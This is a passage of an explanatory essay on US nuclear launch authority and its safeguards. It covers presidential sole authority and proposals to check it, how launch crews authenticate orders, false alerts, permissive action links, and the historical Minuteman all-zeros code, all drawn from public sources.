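Sole authority began partly as a way of restraining the military. President Truman refused to give the Pentagon control of atomic bombs in 1948 because he did not regard them as ordinary military weapons. Later presidents kept control for the same reason, and also because a surprise Soviet attack might require a fast decision. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision. Defenders also argue that voters choose the president to make such decisions and do not elect the officials who might share them.

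Critics reply that the argument from speed applies only to a massive surprise attack. Senator Benjamin Cardin told the 2017 hearing that a conflict growing out of a confrontation with a smaller power such as North Korea was more likely, and that it might leave time to consult Congress. Senator Tom Udall pointed to an inconsistency in the safeguards. The Air Force requires two people for any critical step, to stop one person from launching a weapon by accident or malice, but the president is the only exception.

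Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to make the launch decision, and that the president had this role because of history.

The Constitution makes it harder to judge whether a launch order is lawful, because it gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy chief, told the senators that the president may respond to an attack or forestall an imminent one, but argued that Congress would have to authorise starting a war with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. On that view, a nuclear first strike could be unlawful even if its targets were legitimate and its effects proportionate. Whether Congress can limit the president's launch power by statute is a separate question, which the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons,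 & More from CRS* called unresolved on the day of the hearing.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and eventually discharged him. It held that a launch officer did not need to know. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum later made the case famous, and most retellings follow his account.

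The Air Force's motive was understandable. If every crew wanted proof of the president's sanity before turning its keys, an enemy might doubt that any missile would be launched. But no known procedure, then or now, requires anyone higher up to certify the president's state of mind. The legal duty to refuse unlawful orders doesn't solve this problem, because an unstable president can still give a lawful order.

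### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have twice tried to add an informal check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, reportedly told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Knight-Boyle cites Schlesinger's *New York Times* obituary, published forty years later, which is weaker evidence than a written instruction from the time would be.

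General Mark Milley's case is better documented. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear chain to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. He defended his conduct to Congress that September. According to the Congressional Research Service, he wrote that the chairman belongs to the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command", and that he would take part in a decision conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed.

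By these accounts, Milley asked for a phone call rather than the veto Schlesinger had sought. Milley could say he was only insisting on the normal procedure, which includes the chairman, but he wrote the memorandum when he had his own conduct to defend. If an officer had delayed a valid order because the chairman hadn't answered the phone, the effect would have been much the same as a veto.

A standing instruction to get the defence secretary's approval for a launch order can leave officers in the command centre unsure whom to obey. Suppose an officer knows that an order came from the president, but the secretary refuses to approve it. The officer must decide whether the secretary is giving a lawful instruction, offering advice or obstructing the president, and a colleague on the next shift might decide differently. If the president then dismisses the secretary over the phone, the officer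 must also decide whether the dismissal has taken effect.

Besides whether the president gave the order, the informal check raises the question of whether his order is enough, which no code can settle. Knight-Boyle concludes that subordinates would have had no obligation to follow either man's instruction. She quotes the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who call a safeguard that needs "military disobedience without clear legal backing" unreliable and constitutionally dangerous. Such a safeguard might stop a disastrous order, but it would give unelected officials a power that no law gives them, and it might delay a proper order during an attack.

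### Who could refuse

Kehler responds to these worries by arguing that people in the existing system can already say no. At the 2017 hearing, Cardin asked Kehler whether he would have disobeyed an order for a nuclear first strike that he judged disproportionate, and Kehler said yes. He did not think that skipping the usual consultation would by itself make an order illegal, but in that case he would have told the president, "I have a question about this," and said that he was not ready to proceed.

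Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen next. Kehler said he did not know exactly. McKeon said the president might have the defence secretary order the commander to comply and, if that failed, replace one of them. He thought this would be a constitutional crisis. Senator Todd Young asked what legal standard an officer should apply, for example whether no reasonable person could find the strike proportionate. Neither Kehler nor McKeon could name one.

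Advance legal review only partly helps an officer judge whether a launch order is lawful. Lawyers have already examined the options in the black book, so the officer has good reason to think that the targets and weapons in a given option can be lawful. But the lawyers couldn't examine the circumstances in which a future president would choose it. An option designed as retaliation might be lawful after an attack but unlawful if none has occurred, and the officer on the call has to recognize the difference.

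Any refusal also has to come early, because crews lack the context to judge an order. Knight-Boyle finds that only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command are in a position to refuse it. In a surprise attack, they might have about a minute between the president's decision and the sending of the message. With no attack under way, they could take much longer, so Kehler's answer is most convincing when the president contacts the military first.

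Outside specialists disagree about how much the officers' duty to refuse an unlawful order restrains the president. Wright says that after the president gives the right codes, no one has the authority to stop the process. The Congressional Research Service says that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president, and that legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Kehler's view that officers must refuse an unlawful order is compatible with nobody having the authority to veto a lawful one. But someone has to decide whether an order is lawful, and the president and the officer may disagree. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he couldn't imagine senior officers simply carrying out an illegal order, though he conceded that it was theoretically possible. He was judging people he knew well, and their successors might behave differently.

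### Proposals for a second signature

Betts and Waxman would replace informal resistance with a legal requirement. Under their 2017 proposal, the Secretary of Defense would certify that the order was valid and the Attorney General that it was legal, or designated deputies would do so. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack. Bills in Congress have taken related approaches:

| Proposal | Who would have to act | When | Status |
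|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman, 2017 | Defense Secretary and Attorney General certify the order | Except under enemy attack | Not adopted |
| H.R. 669 and S. 192 | Congress approves | Before a nuclear first strike | Introduced in 2025 |
| H.R. 3564 | Defense Secretary certifies the order to Congress as valid and legal | Before a nuclear first strike | Introduced in 2025 |
| H.R. 8902 | Defense Secretary notifies Congress | Before use without a declaration of war | Introduced in 2022, lapsed |

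Certification has a clear advantage over what Schlesinger and Milley did, because an officer who held back an uncertified order would be following the law, and everyone would know in advance whose consent counted. It would also put the legal question to the Attorney General, who is better placed to answer it than a duty officer.

However, a proper order would then depend on more people. Suppose that each of the two officials has a 95% chance of being reachable and able to decide in time. Both would be available only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so about one proper order in ten would fail. If each official had a deputy with the same, independent chance of being available, the failure rate would fall to about 1 in 200. Deputies would prevent most of these failures, but they would also make the check easier to defeat, since a president refused by one official might look for a more willing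 one. The command centre would also have to authenticate every official who could certify an order, so it would need to issue more codes, and there would be more cards that could be lost.

Delay is a weak objection to the safeguard when the president contacts the military first, since nobody then has to act within minutes. The exemption for enemy attack is a harder problem. Knight-Boyle asks who would decide that an attack was under way and where the threshold would lie. If a warning were enough, the false alarm of November 1979 might have suspended the safeguard. If the law required confirmed explosions, it might prevent the president from launching before missiles landed, which many defence officials would not accept.

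She also doubts that the president's appointees would be much of a check on him, and thinks that giving them a veto would raise constitutional problems. The vice president, whom Udall suggested, would at least be someone voters had elected and the president could not dismiss. McKeon was unsure this was wise and cited the legal adage that "hard cases make bad law."

A vote in Congress, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu propose in H.R. 669 and S. 192, would be a much stronger check because members of Congress don't owe their jobs to the president. It would also be slower, and a public debate could warn the enemy. The bill's scope is uncertain too. Knight-Boyle notes that presidents often use force without a declaration of war, and that requiring a vote in the middle of a war could conflict with the president's powers as commander in chief. Requiring only notification, as in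 the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8902* (2022), would take less time but would leave the decision with the president.

William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the policy analyst Tom Collina would give the president more time to decide, instead of a co-signatory, by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems are designed to run continuously and often fail to restart properly. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert. These objections deserve weight, but they concern the missiles and don't show that a hurried decision is good.

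All three witnesses at the 2017 hearing urged caution about changing the procedure (Reif, 2017, *Senate Examines Launch Authority*). The Cipher Brief quotes Kehler as saying that "when we come up with fixes, we create other problems."

None of the proposals has changed the president's authority as the Congressional Research Service describes it. The Service's list of relevant legislation still includes H.R. 8902, which expired with the Congress that ended in January 2023. The bills from 2025 can remain pending until the present Congress ends in January 2027, but Knight-Boyle thinks such measures are unlikely to pass both houses. A president could require a second signature by executive order, but the next president could cancel the order.

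## How launch crews test an order they receive

Officers who receive an Emergency Action Message from the command centre have only minutes to act. Knight-Boyle, an outside specialist, estimates that land-based missiles could launch as little as two minutes after their crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15. Wright, also an outside specialist, gives 60 seconds and 12 minutes. On either estimate, a crew has time for little more than a checklist.

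### From message to key turn

Launch orders reach a Minuteman launch control centre, an underground bunker, in code, and the two officers on duty must decode them and check that they are genuine. To do this, they compare the code in the message with the one on a *sealed authenticator*, a code card that each crew keeps in a locked safe. U.S. Air Force safety rules let a commander depart from a specific rule in an emergency, but nobody may fire a nuclear weapon before receiving and authenticating a launch order.

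If the codes match, the officers enter the plan number into their computer, unlock the missiles with codes from the message and wait for the launch time. Then they turn the keys. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes the procedure at Delta One, a Minuteman launch centre, where the two launch keys were in a small red safe that the officers opened only after verifying the message. The safe was above the deputy commander's panel. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, describes one key and three switches that the crew must turn at the same moment, which takes four hands.

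A second officer can also catch a misread character or a skipped step. A good forgery would probably deceive both officers, since they compare the same message with the same card.

Under its Personnel Reliability Program, the Air Force also monitors people with access to nuclear weapons for signs that they are mentally, physically or personally unfit for the work. Wiese explains that the programme should remove both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

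A submarine crew compares codes in the same way, but the launch depends on the people aboard. The captain and the executive officer open a safe to get a "fire-control" key. According to Knight-Boyle, a launch reportedly needs four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing to act, an ordered launch would fail about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴), and no other crew could fire that submarine's missiles instead. An unordered launch would need all four to take part, which protects strongly against one disturbed officer but less against a captain's mistake that the others accept. A submarine may also be unable to ask anyone for confirmation, as the Soviet submarine B-59 was in 1962.

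### A code that works once

The mathematician Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, developed a theory of codes for proving that a message is genuine. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, explains it in the nuclear command and control chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. Such a code can resist even an enemy with unlimited computing power, as a small example shows.

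The sender and the receiver agree in advance on a secret key, a pair of whole numbers (*a*, *b*) between 0 and 100. Every possible order also has a number between 0 and 100. To send an order, the sender works out a check number, or *tag*:

tag = *a* × message + *b*, modulo 101

"Modulo 101" means dividing by 101 and keeping only the remainder. Suppose the key is (37, 58) and the order is message 12. Then 37 × 12 + 58 = 502, which leaves a remainder of 98 when divided by 101. The sender transmits "12, 98", where 98 is the tag. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and accepts the message because the tags match.

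Suppose an enemy wants the receiver to accept message 13 instead. If the enemy has intercepted nothing, every tag from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be right, so a guess succeeds 1 time in 101.

Intercepting "12, 98" doesn't improve those odds. The enemy learns that 12*a* + *b* leaves a remainder of 98 when divided by 101, but each of the 101 possible values of *a* has exactly one matching value of *b*. That leaves 101 possible keys, and because 101 is prime, each gives a different tag for message 13. The right tag is 34, but nothing in the intercepted message makes 34 likelier than any other number, so a faster computer wouldn't help. A designer can lower the enemy's chance by using a larger prime, and one near a billion would reduce it to about 1 in a billion.

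The protection disappears if the sender uses the key twice. An enemy who sees both "12, 98" and "13, 34" can subtract one equation from the other. The messages differ by 1, so *a* is the difference between the tags, 34 − 98 = −64, which is 37 modulo 101. Putting 37 back into the first equation gives *b* = 58. The enemy then has the key and can forge any order. Using each key only once prevents this. It also stops an enemy from replaying a recorded genuine order, if the receiver discards the key after accepting a message.

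This arithmetic illustrates the principle but does not describe the American system, whose codes are secret. In published accounts, the sealed authenticator seems more like a password, with the same code on the card and in the message. It is unclear from these accounts whether the code also depends on the contents of the order. If it doesn't, someone who could alter a message in transit might change the order and leave the code as it was. In the worked example, changing the message would almost always make the tag wrong.

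Both kinds of code require the receiver to hold the same secret as the sender, so anyone who could read the card in the safe could produce a message that passes the crew's test. This is presumably one reason for sealing the card.

### Two votes from five crews

American land-based missiles have a further check involving several crews. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres, each with its own two-officer crew. When a crew turns its keys, it sends a "launch vote". According to a caption in Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, a crew can send its vote to any number of the squadron's missiles, and two different votes enable a launch.

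The rule serves both sides of the always/never dilemma, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each crew independently fails to act on a proper order 10% of the time. The launch fails if all five crews fail, or if only one acts:

- All five fail: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001
- Exactly one acts: 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045

The total is 0.00046, or about 0.05%, even though each crew is rather unreliable.

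Suppose each of the five crews independently goes rogue with a small probability *r*. There are ten ways to pick two crews out of five, so the chance that at least two go rogue and launch without an order is about 10*r*². If *r* is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 1 in 100,000. The table compares the two-vote rule with other rules a designer could have chosen.

| Votes needed, out of five | Ordered launch fails | Launch without an order |
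|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001% | about 1 in 200 |
| Two | about 0.05% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Three | about 0.9% | about 1 in 100 million |
| Five | about 41% | 1 in a million billion |

Requiring two votes instead of one makes a rogue launch 500 times less likely, and the chance that the force fails to launch when properly ordered stays very small. Requiring all five votes would raise that chance to about two in five.

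The rule also limits what a crew can achieve by refusing. Knight-Boyle notes that the launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, since three whole crews could abstain and still leave the two votes needed. Four officers could stop it if each were in a different bunker, because a crew needs both its officers to vote and only one complete crew would remain. But Wiese reports that other launch centres can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, and that an aircraft can launch the missiles by radio if every crew on the ground is compromised.

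### When crews fail together

All these figures assume that the crews fail independently. If a single fault kept 1 order in 100 from reaching any of the five crews, the failure rate would rise from about 0.05% to about 1%, and adding more crews would hardly reduce it. Or suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a convincing false order reaches every crew. The crews would follow their instructions and vote to launch, so the risk of a launch that nobody ordered would be about ten times the figure in the table.

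In October 2010 a fault of the first kind occurred at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. Launch crews lost normal contact with 50 missiles, a whole squadron, for less than an hour. The Air Force traced the failure to hardware in one launch centre, which disrupted communication between the other centres and the missiles. The voting rule could not help, because all five crews had the same problem at once. Officials said they could still have launched the missiles from the air, using a backup that did not depend on the underground network.

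An officer of the wing at the same base later told Wiese that there were "no single points of failure anywhere in the weapon system". The 2010 fault is a counterexample for the five launch centres alone, though the claim may be true if the system includes the aircraft. The fault threatened the "always" requirement, but there is no sign that it made an unordered launch more likely.

Crews can also share bad habits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that in April and May of one year, at two bases in different states, crews deliberately left the blast door of their launch centre open while one of the two officers slept. The rules let one officer nap on duty, but both must be awake when the door is open. Neither crew was close to launching anything. But if officers at separate bases take the same shortcut, a calculation that treats their lapses as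 unrelated will underestimate the risk.

US Strategic Command has a figure for the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The institute criticizes the command for not combining this figure with its estimates of weapon reliability, which leaves the overall chance that an order succeeds unknown. As defined, the measure covers only valid orders, so a crew that would act on an invalid one could still score perfectly.

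### The right code word on the wrong tape

The clearest public case of an unauthorised message carrying a genuine code comes from civil defence. In 1971 the Emergency Broadcast System was meant to let the president address the country within minutes of an attack. American radio and television stations received sealed envelopes containing code words for each day, one to authenticate an alert and another to authenticate its cancellation.

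On Saturday 20 February 1971, a warning centre in Colorado was due to send its usual test at 9:30 a.m. Eastern time. A civilian clerk with 15 years' experience put the wrong punched tape into the transmitter and sent the alert meant for a real emergency, according to *The EBS fiasco*, published the following week in the trade magazine *Broadcasting*. In an account published by the Goethe-Institut, a broadcaster at a Chicago television station recalled opening a red envelope with shaking hands and finding that the day's word, "hatefulness", matched the one in the message.

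The code check worked as designed and correctly showed where the message came from. But only the president could order an alert, and he hadn't. A single clerk had been able to send a message carrying presidential authority because the code word was already on the tape.

Most stations did not believe the alert. It had arrived exactly when they expected a test, and to one executive the odds against a real emergency at that moment "seemed astronomical". They also looked for other signs. The direct line between Washington stations and the White House stayed silent. In New York, an alarm bell that should have accompanied a real alert did not ring, and one station noticed that its network was sending no emergency reports. Managers at another New York station said they might have switched to emergency programming if the message had come during something like the Cuban missile crisis.

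Staff at WGN in Chicago followed the instructions, authenticating the message twice and beginning to broadcast the alert eight minutes after it arrived. Two minutes later a news agency reported the error, and WGN stopped. But the first official cancellation lacked the correct code word, and WGN did not receive an authenticated one until 37 minutes after the alert. Until then, anyone relying on the codes alone would have believed the false alert even after the cancellation arrived.

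Several senators were as angry with the stations as with the clerk. John Stennis, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, complained that tests had become so routine that stations ignored what might have been a real warning. The stations' doubts prevented a wider panic, but they would also have kept a real alert off the air if it had been sent at 9:30 on a Saturday. Launch crews train constantly to act when the codes match, so they are much more likely to act on a message, as WGN did.

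The remedies added checks outside the code. The warning centre moved the real tape to a separate desk drawer, and the news agencies that relayed alerts began confirming them with other government sources. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *EBS Activation and Termination Procedures*, a set of instructions from a few years later, includes a reminder to the operator to "check tape" and a separate telephone call to confirm each alert. It also tells operators to send the weekly tests at random times, which would keep staff more attentive but remove the clue that had made most stations suspicious in 1971.

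### A drill that said it was not a drill

In a preliminary finding, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) said that the employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert on 13 January 2018 had done so on purpose, because he believed a missile was coming (WABE, *Worker Who Sent Hawaii False Alert Thought Missile Attack Was Imminent*). Early accounts had said that he pressed the wrong button.

At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency started an unannounced missile drill. An FCC official told the Senate Commerce Committee that the recording used for the drill contained the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also the text of a live alert, including "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert wrote that he heard only the second phrase. According to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, other officers who heard the recording said they had known it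 was an exercise. The officer who sent the alert refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators could not question him about his written statement.

The officer sent the warning to the whole state two minutes after the drill began. People who could have corrected him were in the same room, but the state agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert, according to the FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The agency introduced such a rule afterwards, for tests as well as real warnings. A two-person rule would very probably have worked in this case, because the second person would have had better information than the first. In a launch crew, both officers have the same message.

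Nobody had prepared for a mistake, either. The agency took 13 minutes to post a first correction on social media and much longer to send one by text message. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, a federal inspector general found that state officials contacted the Federal Emergency Management Agency twice for help, although they already had the authority to cancel the alert.

The drill contained material that looked or sounded real, as did the test data that reached NORAD's live screens in 1979. A drill has to be realistic to be useful, but people then rely heavily on the label that marks it as a drill, and a distracted listener can miss it.

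### The disputed order on Okinawa

John Bordne, a missile mechanic on Okinawa during the Cuban missile crisis, claimed that an American crew there received a mistaken launch order that passed the code check. Kyodo News published his claim in 2015, in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*. *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*, in Stars and Stripes, gives the fullest comparison of his account with those of other veterans.

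Bordne says that in the early hours of 28 October 1962 his crew received a coded order to launch its four nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles, and that the code was correct. The crew's captain, William Bassett, opened the pouch with the launch keys and the targets. Only one missile was aimed at the Soviet Union, and the men could not see why other countries should be attacked. A lieutenant in charge of another crew was going ahead with his launch, so Bassett sent two armed airmen to stop him. Bassett then asked the major who had sent the order to confirm or cancel it, and the nervous major cancelled it within seconds.

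On this account, the codes did not stop a mistaken order. Bassett stopped it because he doubted its content and called the sender back. He could see the targets and believed he had time to ask, which may not be true of every crew.

Six other airmen who served at the Okinawa sites told Stars and Stripes they did not believe the story. Gene Stirewalt, whose team reviewed the crews' performance, said the team would have been deeply involved in any investigation of such an error. Dave Cooper, who maintained the missiles' engines, said a mechanic like Bordne could not have known the targets. Air Force historians found no record of the incident, and Bassett has died.

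The supporting evidence is weak. Kyodo relied on a second, unnamed member of Bordne's crew to confirm the order. When Stars and Stripes found him, he said he had been in the power room and heard nothing about a launch order until Bordne told him more than fifty years later. Kyodo also interviewed two other veterans who doubted the story, but its reports left out their doubts.

Bordne replies that his critics were not on duty or are jealous that the Air Force has cleared only him to speak. Sagan, the Stanford political scientist, told Stars and Stripes that a mention of the incident in the squadron's official history would be strong confirmation, but that an omission would not be strong evidence against it, because organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. That is fair for official records, but it doesn't explain why several men in their seventies, with no obvious reason to protect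 the Air Force, remember no such incident. The story remains one man's uncorroborated memory, which is too weak to count as a known case of the codes failing or of a crew's judgment succeeding.

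## Locks on the weapons themselves

A sealed authenticator helps a crew that wants to obey only valid orders, but it does nothing to stop a thief or a crew that wants to fire without an order. A *Permissive Action Link* (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. If the crew doesn't have the code, preventing an unauthorized launch depends much less on the crew's discipline and more on whether it is able to arm the weapon without a valid order.

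Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who pieced together the history of these locks from open and declassified sources, distinguishes two kinds that writers often confuse (*The secret code is 00000000*, 2004). A permissive action link (PAL) is part of the weapon and sits behind its tamper-resistant barrier, while a *use control system* governs the missile or aircraft that carries the weapon. A warhead stolen from its missile would therefore still have its PAL but not the use control system.

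### American bombs on allied runways

In early 1960 the United States began deploying nuclear weapons more widely in Europe, including at bases where allied crews would deliver them. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons for Congress, toured the sites that December and returned critical of the arrangements for keeping the weapons under American control. This account comes from *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a declassified history by an engineer who worked on weapon safety there for three decades.

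Harold Agnew, a division leader at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along as scientific adviser. According to a description quoted in Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), the visitors found an aircraft loaded with live nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a German or Turkish pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. Someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

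Agnew already knew of a switch that might do better. Two Sandia engineers had briefed him on it that year. Their colleague Don Wilkes had invented it for demolition charges, which soldiers carry to the target and set off with a timer. Sandia was fitting many other weapons with sensors that prevented arming until they detected the conditions of a real flight, but these were no use for charges that don't fly. Wilkes's switch prevented arming until it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. After the trip, Agnew realised that if Americans kept the series secret, the same switch could stop an allied crew from using the bomb.

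Three high-level committees studied the idea in 1961 and early 1962. Some of the studies recommended no lock, on the grounds that guards were enough. The armed services had the name changed from "Prescribed" to "Permissive" Action Link, a change Stevens connects with the argument between civilian and military officials over control of the weapons. According to a National Security Archive text reposted by OpEdNews, an official named Pender objected that a lock could not prevent someone from seizing a weapon, but conceded that it would probably remove the main motive for doing so.

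In 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, gave Kennedy five options for which nuclear weapons to lock. OpEdNews reports that the narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the weapons assigned to allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy went further on 6 June 1962, when he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons deployed in support of NATO. The weapons laboratories received an extra $23 million for the work. Anderson puts the number of weapons at 7,000 and presents the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis came four months later.

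Anderson and Bellovin disagree about whom the locks were meant to stop. Anderson says that the government sold the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, but that Wiesner worried most about a deranged American officer. Bellovin wrote in 2004 that the threat was physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. The best evidence is Wiesner's own memorandum, part of which appears in Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004). Wiesner thought a lock would give "probably decisive" protection against "individual psychotics" and would deter unauthorised use by "military forces holding the weapons". Those words cover Americans as well as allies, so Bellovin's statement is too strong. But the directive applied only to weapons for NATO, which fits Bellovin's view that concern about custody abroad got the locks approved.

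American generals resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted, and feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. Bellovin says they came to accept the locks because they could then place weapons near the front line without giving the Soviets a usable bomb if the position fell. The worry about reliability had some basis, since the batteries and chargers for the first PALs caused problems in the field, and Sandia sent two engineers to Europe to help the troops fix them.

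### What the locks do

The first PALs were electromechanical switches with four-digit codes. Later codes had six digits and then twelve, and the newest PALs contain a microprocessor. In 1981, nearly twenty years after Kennedy's directive, half of the locks were still mechanical combination locks.

Longer codes help most when the lock also limits wrong guesses. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock disables the weapon after five wrong entries. Someone guessing a four-digit code would have a 5 in 10,000 chance of success, or 1 in 2,000. With a twelve-digit code, the chance would be 1 in 200 billion. But a frightened crew that mistyped a genuine code too often would also disable the weapon, so the limit makes unauthorized use less likely but authorized use less reliable.

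The weapon is also supposed to disable itself if anyone tries to get around the lock. Anderson quotes the design goal that a thief with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory should still be unable to detonate it without the code. He says competing agencies attack the designs as part of testing. Their results are secret, so outsiders don't know how close the designers came to that goal.

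A technician who opens a bomb to change its power supply might learn its code, and if every bomb had the same code, he would then know them all. Giving each small batch its own code limits the damage, but the president may want to release thousands of weapons at once, or only one category, such as the nuclear artillery in Germany. The system therefore needs a master code from which it can calculate each batch's code, using a calculation that nobody can reverse. A technician who learns one batch code then can't use it to work out the master code.

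Safety devices also keep a weapon from arming, but they guard against accidents. A missile warhead should experience strong acceleration and then free fall, and an artillery shell should experience thousands of times the force of gravity. Sensors block arming until those conditions occur, so a warhead that falls off a truck stays inert. Another device blocks arming until it receives an electrical pattern that a fire or a short circuit would be extremely unlikely to produce. Bellovin points out that this pattern isn't classified. It doesn't need to be secret, because the device isn't meant to stop a person from arming the weapon.

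Under the American rule that Anderson describes, a warhead can detonate only with authorisation, the right environment and a deliberate command from the officer in charge of the aircraft, ship or unit. In early systems, authorisation meant only that someone had entered a four-digit code.

Sandia kept the safety devices physically separate from the coded locks and gave them to different engineering teams. Stevens explains that a safety device should hold until the last practicable moment, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. But a coded lock should open as soon as the crew has a proper authorisation, so that the weapon is ready.

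He gives the example of NATO bombs on alert under ageing F-4 aircraft, which couldn't send the safety signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force preferred to disable the safety device in advance, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert without one of their two protections against accidental detonation. They still had their coded locks, but these would not have protected against an accidental detonation in a fire.

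### Splitting a code

One person with the whole code can open the lock alone. To prevent this, some early American combination locks allowed the code to be split between two people, each holding half the digits. But someone with three digits of a six-digit code has only 1,000 possibilities left to try, down from 1,000,000, and if either holder dies, the code is lost.

In 1979 the cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a better method, called *secret sharing*. Suppose the code is 42 and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks another number at random, here 17, and calculates a share for each officer:

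share = 42 + 17 × officer's number, modulo 101

Officer 1 gets 59, officer 2 gets 76 and officer 3 gets 93. The shares lie on a straight line, and the code is the point where the line would be for an officer numbered 0. Two points fix a line, so any two officers can work back to it:

| Officers | Step between neighbouring shares | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 76 − 59 = 17 | 59 − 17 = 42 |
| 2 and 3 | 93 − 76 = 17 | 76 − 2 × 17 = 42 |
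| 1 and 3 | (93 − 59) ÷ 2 = 17 | 59 − 17 = 42 |

One officer alone learns nothing about the code. Officer 1 knows only that the code plus the random number leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 101. The code could be 42 with a random number of 17, 43 with 16, or 60 with 100 (since 160 also leaves 59). As with the one-time codes for messages, all 101 possibilities remain equally likely, so officer 1 has no better chance of guessing the code than an outsider. The same is true of officers 2 and 3.

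The method also works for more complicated rules. Anderson imagines one for use after a British prime minister has been assassinated, under which two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a weapon. Each minister's share is a point on a line, as in the earlier example, and each general's is a point on a plane that contains the line.

Secret sharing would be sensible for a nuclear state, but the public evidence that any country uses it for nuclear weapons is a claim in Anderson's textbook. He writes that military systems typically let any two of several holders act, but cites no order, manual or weapon to support this. He also writes that American fears of losing the president and his successors to a Soviet strike helped inspire the mathematics. Bellovin mentions schemes for shared control only as something cryptography makes possible.

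### Eight zeros

The directive of June 1962 did not cover missiles based in the United States. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a declassified paper from August 1963 titled "Permissive Link for Minuteman", so officials were soon considering locks for those missiles too. According to Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, these locks were a technical control on the American launch crews in the bunkers, and senior officers had access to the codes.

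Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the lock provided no real control. He claimed that until 1977 the panel that unlocked Minuteman missiles had to be set to 00000000, that every crew knew this, and that checking the setting was part of the launch checklist. The National Park Service dates his Air Force service to 1972–1974 and records that he was responsible for ten Minuteman missiles, with forty more as backup. The Air Force told Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman.

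Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to a technical manual in force in June 1973, the code switches will be set at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That phrase leaves room for a different setting in wartime, but Blair reports that the launch checklist in the same manual has no step for entering another code; the crew just turned a switch. A manual from March 1978 does have such a step.

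The strongest evidence that launch centres once held the launch enable code is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. It describes a programme called Rivet Save, which required the command to end each centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code". A new panel would then unlock the missiles only after the crew received a code in the launch order.

Blair was defending his own claim and chose which passages to quote, but the passages are specific and consistent with each other, and he gives page numbers. The evidence for the zeros is the 1973 manual and his memory of the procedure. The command's own historians support the more important point, that crews needed no code from outside. The Air Force may have meant something narrower, for instance that a panel permanently set to zeros isn't a code at all, but that would have done little to reassure Congress.

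Retellings of the story often say the warheads were unlocked. Bellovin objected in 2004 that Blair had confused PALs with use control systems, and the panel did control whether the missile would accept a launch command. That correction matters for a stolen warhead, but much less for a crew in its bunker with working missiles, because the panel was there to restrain the crew.

Accounts also differ on why the system changed. Bellovin credits Blair with alerting Congress. Blair himself said the Air Force wanted to save money by using fewer crews. In his account, the remaining officers would be on duty more often, so the Air Force decided to let one of the two nap during a shift, and the lock compensated for having only one officer awake. Blair adds that officers had already been sleeping on duty, which broke the two-person rule. Today, according to Wiese, the National Security Agency and US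 Strategic Command supply the codes that enable and launch the missiles.

### Submarines, and the British exception

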